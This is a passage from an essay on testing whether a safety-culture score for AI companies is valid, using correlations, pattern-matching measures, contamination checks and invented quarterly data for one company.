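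The score is also hard to refute. With nine companies, the observed correlation would have to be −0.54 or lower for the 95% interval to exclude a correlation of 0.2. The prediction therefore uses a looser standard than a significance test and treats an average below zero as a loss. That result should reduce confidence in the score without settling the matter.

The sign of the correlation alone is weak evidence of a relation. If the expected correlation is 0.34, nine companies will show a positive correlation 81% of the time, compared with 50% if there is no relation. For someone who began with even odds, seeing a positive correlation would raise the probability of a relation from 50% to about 62%.

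Reducing measurement error is often easier than finding more companies. If having companies report their safety staff under one definition raised the reliability of headcount from 0.4 to 0.8, the expected correlation would rise from 0.34 to 0.48, and the number of companies needed would fall from 66 to 32.

### Scoring the whole pattern

Looking at one correlation at a time wastes information, because the theory also predicts which quantities the score should *not* correlate with. *Quantifying Construct Validity* (Westen and Rosenthal, 2003) proposed two ways to measure how well the data fit a whole pattern of predictions.

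Their simpler measure, r-alerting, is the correlation between the predicted and observed correlations. In their example, a new test of social intelligence should correlate 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.4 with five other measures. The observed values are 0.30, 0.10, 0.20, 0.00 and −0.20. All but one are closer to zero than predicted, but they follow roughly the same pattern, so r-alerting is 0.88.

The second measure, r-contrast, also takes into account the strength of the observed correlations, the number of cases and how closely the comparison measures are related to one another. Westen and Rosenthal show the difference with data from 266 clinicians who each described an adolescent patient. A new measure of one personality disorder had an r-alerting of 0.96 and an r-contrast of 0.80. When Westen and Rosenthal divided the observed correlations by ten, r-alerting stayed at 0.96 but r-contrast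 fell to 0.10.

The method can also compare rival explanations. Bombel, Mihura and Meyer used it on 100 clinical cases to test two explanations of what an inkblot scale measures (*An Examination of the Construct Validity of the Rorschach Mutuality of Autonomy*). For a culture score, an obvious rival explanation is that it mostly measures how big and established a company is. The table gives invented predictions under both explanations and an invented result. "Extra departures" means the departure rate of safety staff minus that of other technical staff.

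| Quantity | Predicted if the score measures culture | Predicted if it measures size | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing window | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Safety headcount | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Safety compute share | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Number of employees | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Company age | 0 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Extra departures | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.25 |

The r-alerting is 0.87 for the culture account and 0.37 for the size account. Because r-alerting does not adjust for the number of companies, this large gap is not necessarily a clear win for culture.

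To find r-contrast, the investigator first subtracts the average culture prediction (0.1) from each of the six, which gives weights of 3, 2, 1, −1, −1 and −4 in tenths. Multiplying each weight by its observed correlation, converted to the same scale as before, and adding up the results gives 2.71. The squared weights add up to 32. If the six quantities have a typical correlation of 0.2 with one another, the test statistic is

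2.71 × √((9 − 3) / (32 × (1 − 0.2) × 1.04)) = 1.29

The 1.04 is a correction that depends on the size of the observed correlations. A value of 1.29 or higher would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The 1.29 corresponds to an r-contrast of 0.47, with a 95% interval from −0.28 to 0.87.

The pattern isn't significant either, but it is stronger evidence than any one of the six correlations. If the same correlations held in a larger group, a test of the pattern would have 80% power with about 32 companies, roughly half as many as a test of a single correlation of 0.34 requires.

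The method needs a fairly wide set of predictions. With only staffing, compute and testing time, the observed order of the correlations would match the predicted order by chance one time in six. As Westen and Rosenthal point out, the method also tests whether the predictions are accurate, not whether the culture score is good. If an investigator correctly predicted that a culture score would correlate 0.6 with favourable press coverage and 0.1 with testing time, the method would give a high result even though those correlations would show that the score measures publicity.

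### Looking for more cases

If there are too few companies, an investigator can try to get several observations from each. Nine companies with ten teams apiece would supply 90 pairs of culture scores and testing times. But teams in one company share executives, budgets and launch dates, so they are not 90 independent tests. A standard approximation divides the number of observations by

1 + (teams per company − 1) × A × B

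Here A and B are the shares of the variation in culture scores and testing times that lie between companies rather than within them. If A is 0.5 and B is 0.6, the 90 teams count as about 24 independent cases (90 / 3.7). If all the variation lies between companies, they again count as only nine. Safety compute share is mainly a company-level measure, so surveying more teams will do little to test that prediction.

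A relation that holds between companies may also disappear or reverse between teams within a company. Imagine that Company A's three teams have culture scores of 3.6, 3.4 and 3.2 and test their products for 20, 24 and 28 days. Company B's teams score 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6 and test for 8, 12 and 16 days. Company A has the higher average score and the longer average test, as predicted. Yet inside each company, the team with the lowest score tests longest, perhaps because managers test the riskiest product longest and put its team under the most pressure. Pooling all six teams gives a correlation of 0.54, even though the correlation within each company is negative. An investigator should therefore analyse differences between companies separately from differences between teams within each company.

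A company that releases four models in a year has four testing windows but roughly one culture, so averaging the windows makes the measurement more reliable without increasing the number of companies. If one window has a reliability of 0.4, the average of four comparable windows has a reliability of (4 × 0.4) / (1 + 3 × 0.4) = 0.73. The expected correlation then rises from 0.34 to 0.46, and the number of companies needed falls from 66 to 36. This assumes that the launches are similar, so a flagship and a minor update should not go into the same average without some adjustment.

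New editions of a rating add little evidence. Seven companies appear in both the Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, and their scores in the two editions have a correlation of 0.94. Only xAI's score changed by more than 0.3 points. If safety staffing is nearly as stable, with a correlation of 0.8 from one year to the next, the 14 pairs of scores and staff numbers provide about as much evidence as eight companies measured once.

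Studying changes within a company is more promising because stable differences between companies, such as age, country and founding story, can't explain why one company's testing windows got shorter between spring and autumn. But this tests whether a company's testing time changes with its culture, not whether companies with better cultures test longer. In a reply to a critic, Borsboom (2015) defends a causal reading of psychological measurement models that concerns differences between people and requires no assumption about what an intervention would do inside one person. Similarly, careful companies might test longer than careless ones even if improving one company's culture had no effect on its testing for years. A regulator comparing companies needs the relation between companies, but a board that wants to know whether its reforms are working needs the relation over time.

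### When the match is built in

Checking the institute's grades against testing windows involves criterion contamination, because the score already includes the thing used to check it. The overall score is the average of six domains, and one of them, Risk Assessment, covers external testing before release. Suppose that grades in this domain were perfectly correlated with testing time, and that the average of the other five varied just as much but was unrelated to it. The overall score would still have a correlation of 1 / √(5² + 1²) = 0.20 with testing time, which is as large as some of the real relations an investigator hopes to find. If two domains were contaminated in this way, the correlation would be 0.45.

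An outsider can't remove just the testing indicator, because the Future of Life Institute lets reviewers weight the indicators within a domain as they see fit, but can drop the whole domain. Averaging the published letter grades for the other five domains changes the ranking only by swapping Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were 0.01 apart. The remaining grades may still partly reflect staffing, because the existential safety domain covers published safety research, which depends partly on how many researchers a company employs.

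Safety researchers in construction give similar advice. CSRA's one-page flyer, *Measuring Safety Culture is like measuring a bowl of spaghetti and meatballs*, compares safety activities to meatballs, which are easy to count, and perceptions to spaghetti. It recommends measuring each with its own instrument and not adding the results into a single safety culture score. For AI companies, this would mean basing the culture score on a staff survey and leaving out staffing, compute and testing time. The institute warns that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

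Contamination can also come from what the raters have read. The institute's seven reviewers worked from the same evidence file, which included news reports. If a widely read story about rushed testing lowers a company's grade, and an investigator then takes the testing time from that same story, the grade and the testing time will agree whether or not the grade reflects culture.

Reviewers can agree because they have read the same news, so agreement doesn't show that their grades reflect culture. Suppose 40% of the variation in one reviewer's grades reflects culture, 20% reflects news that all seven reviewers have read, and 40% is personal error. Averaging the seven reviewers' grades cuts the variation from personal error to a seventh but leaves the effect of the news unchanged. The averages would appear to have a reliability of 0.91, but only 61% of their variation would reflect culture.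 Outsiders can't calculate the agreement for this index because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A cleaner check would take testing times from the evaluators' own records and culture scores from people who had not seen them.

Company size and age are harder to control for. If size has a correlation of 0.5 with both the score and safety headcount, it alone produces a correlation of 0.25 between them. Investigators usually hold such factors constant statistically, as Feng and Teo did with danger on building sites. With nine companies, controlling for both size and age raises the correlation needed for significance from 0.67 to 0.75. An investigator can perhaps use only one such control, and should choose it in advance. Dividing safety staff by technical staff already removes some of the effect of size.

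Reactive spending pushes the correlation the other way, since companies with weak cultures may spend heavily after a scandal. The fixed time lag does not remove this problem and may make it worse, because a score that drops during a scandal will precede the spending that the scandal causes. Researchers can guard against this by deciding beforehand which public incidents count and reporting the results both with and without the two quarters after each one, so that readers can see whether the score works only when those quarters are left out.

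### What correlations cannot establish

All of these calculations depend on correlations being relevant to what a score measures. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that correlations are mostly irrelevant to this. They hold that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure causes its results, so they want researchers to study how the attribute produces the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

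In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh reject the idea that measuring is just correlating, partly because correlations are too common. If correlation were enough, everything would measure everything else to some extent and all tests would be valid. For example, the number of times a company's blog uses the word "safety" probably correlates with its safety headcount, but few people would call the word count a measure of its safety culture.

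The objection is right that no set of correlations proves what a culture score measures, but it confuses validity with validation. Validity is whether an instrument measures something, and validation is how people come to be justified in believing that it does. Larroulet Philippi (2020) draws this distinction in *Valid for What?*, and Borsboom and colleagues draw it themselves. Correlations are evidence used in validation. If culture causes both the survey answers and the budgets, the two should normally move together, so finding that they don't is a reason to doubt the score, even under the causal definition of validity.

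Larroulet Philippi also finds it unclear how much causation the causal definition requires. If all variation in the attribute must show up in the scores, and nothing else may affect them, no real test qualifies. Staff surveys wouldn't, since a bad week can change someone's answers. If some variation in the attribute need only cause some variation in the scores, far too much qualifies. Culture affects hiring, so safety headcount would be a valid measure of culture, and so would anything that headcount affects. He concludes that validity depends on what the measurement is for. A survey that ranks companies correctly but barely changes from year to year could be valid for an investor choosing among them but nearly useless to a manager tracking reforms.

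Borsboom and his co-authors' advice to study how culture produces the scores is still worth following, because such a study doesn't need many companies. An investigator could ask employees which events they had in mind when they agreed or disagreed that management puts safety before launches. The score probably reflects the company's priorities if employees mention refused requests for chips and postponed releases, but probably not if they mention the chief executive's speeches.

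A company could go further by surveying a different random tenth of its staff each month. If it unexpectedly delayed a launch for safety reasons, it could then compare answers from just before and just after the delay. Answers about safety priorities should improve, while answers about pay should hardly change. That result would be direct evidence, from a single company, that what managers do affects the score.

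### One company over four quarters

In an invented example, a company surveys 200 employees every quarter on a four-point scale. Before the year begins, an investigator predicts that if the average score falls by 0.2 or more, three things will follow. Safety's share of compute will be at least a tenth lower in the next quarter, the testing window for the next launch will be at least five days shorter, and safety headcount as a share of technical staff will fall by at least half a percentage point within two quarters.

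The score then falls from 3.0 to 2.7 in the second quarter. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, sampling error in the difference is only about 0.06, so the fall is probably real. The table shows two ways the year could continue.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey score, in both versions | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| **Version A** | | | | |
| Safety compute share | 6.0% | 6.1% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
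| Testing window (days) | 30 | 29 | 21 | 22 |
| Safety headcount share | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| **Version B** | | | | |
| Safety compute share | 6.0% | 6.1% | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| Testing window (days) | 30 | 29 | 34 | 35 |
| Safety headcount share | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.4% | 10.9% |

Version A supports the score. All three quantities fell by more than the required amount and within the predicted time. Employees also reported the change before it appeared in the company's figures, so they can't simply have been reacting to published cuts. They may have heard about the cuts in planning meetings, but that wouldn't count against the score, which is supposed to measure what staff know about managers' priorities.

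One rushed product launch could reduce safety staffing, safety compute and testing time together, so the three successes at one company are not independent evidence. Suppose the investigator thinks this pattern had a 60% chance of appearing if the score is valid and a 20% chance if it isn't. Someone who began with even odds should then be 75% confident that the score is valid. The same result at three unrelated companies would raise that to 96%. But a new rival model can put all AI companies under pressure in the same quarter, so the real figure would be lower than 96%.

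Version B counts against the score. Employees said safety had lost priority, but over the next six months the company gave safety work more chips, people and testing time. The investigator checked the list of incidents agreed on in advance and found none that could have forced these increases. If Version B had a 10% chance of occurring if the score is valid and a 30% chance if it isn't, confidence in the score's validity should fall from 50% to 25%.

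The rest of the survey suggests an explanation. The company froze pay in the second quarter, and satisfaction with pay fell from 3.1 to 2.6. Employees may have been annoyed with management in general and rated it lower on everything, including safety. The investigator could measure the safety answers relative to the pay answers, but would need a new written prediction and another year of data to test the revised score.
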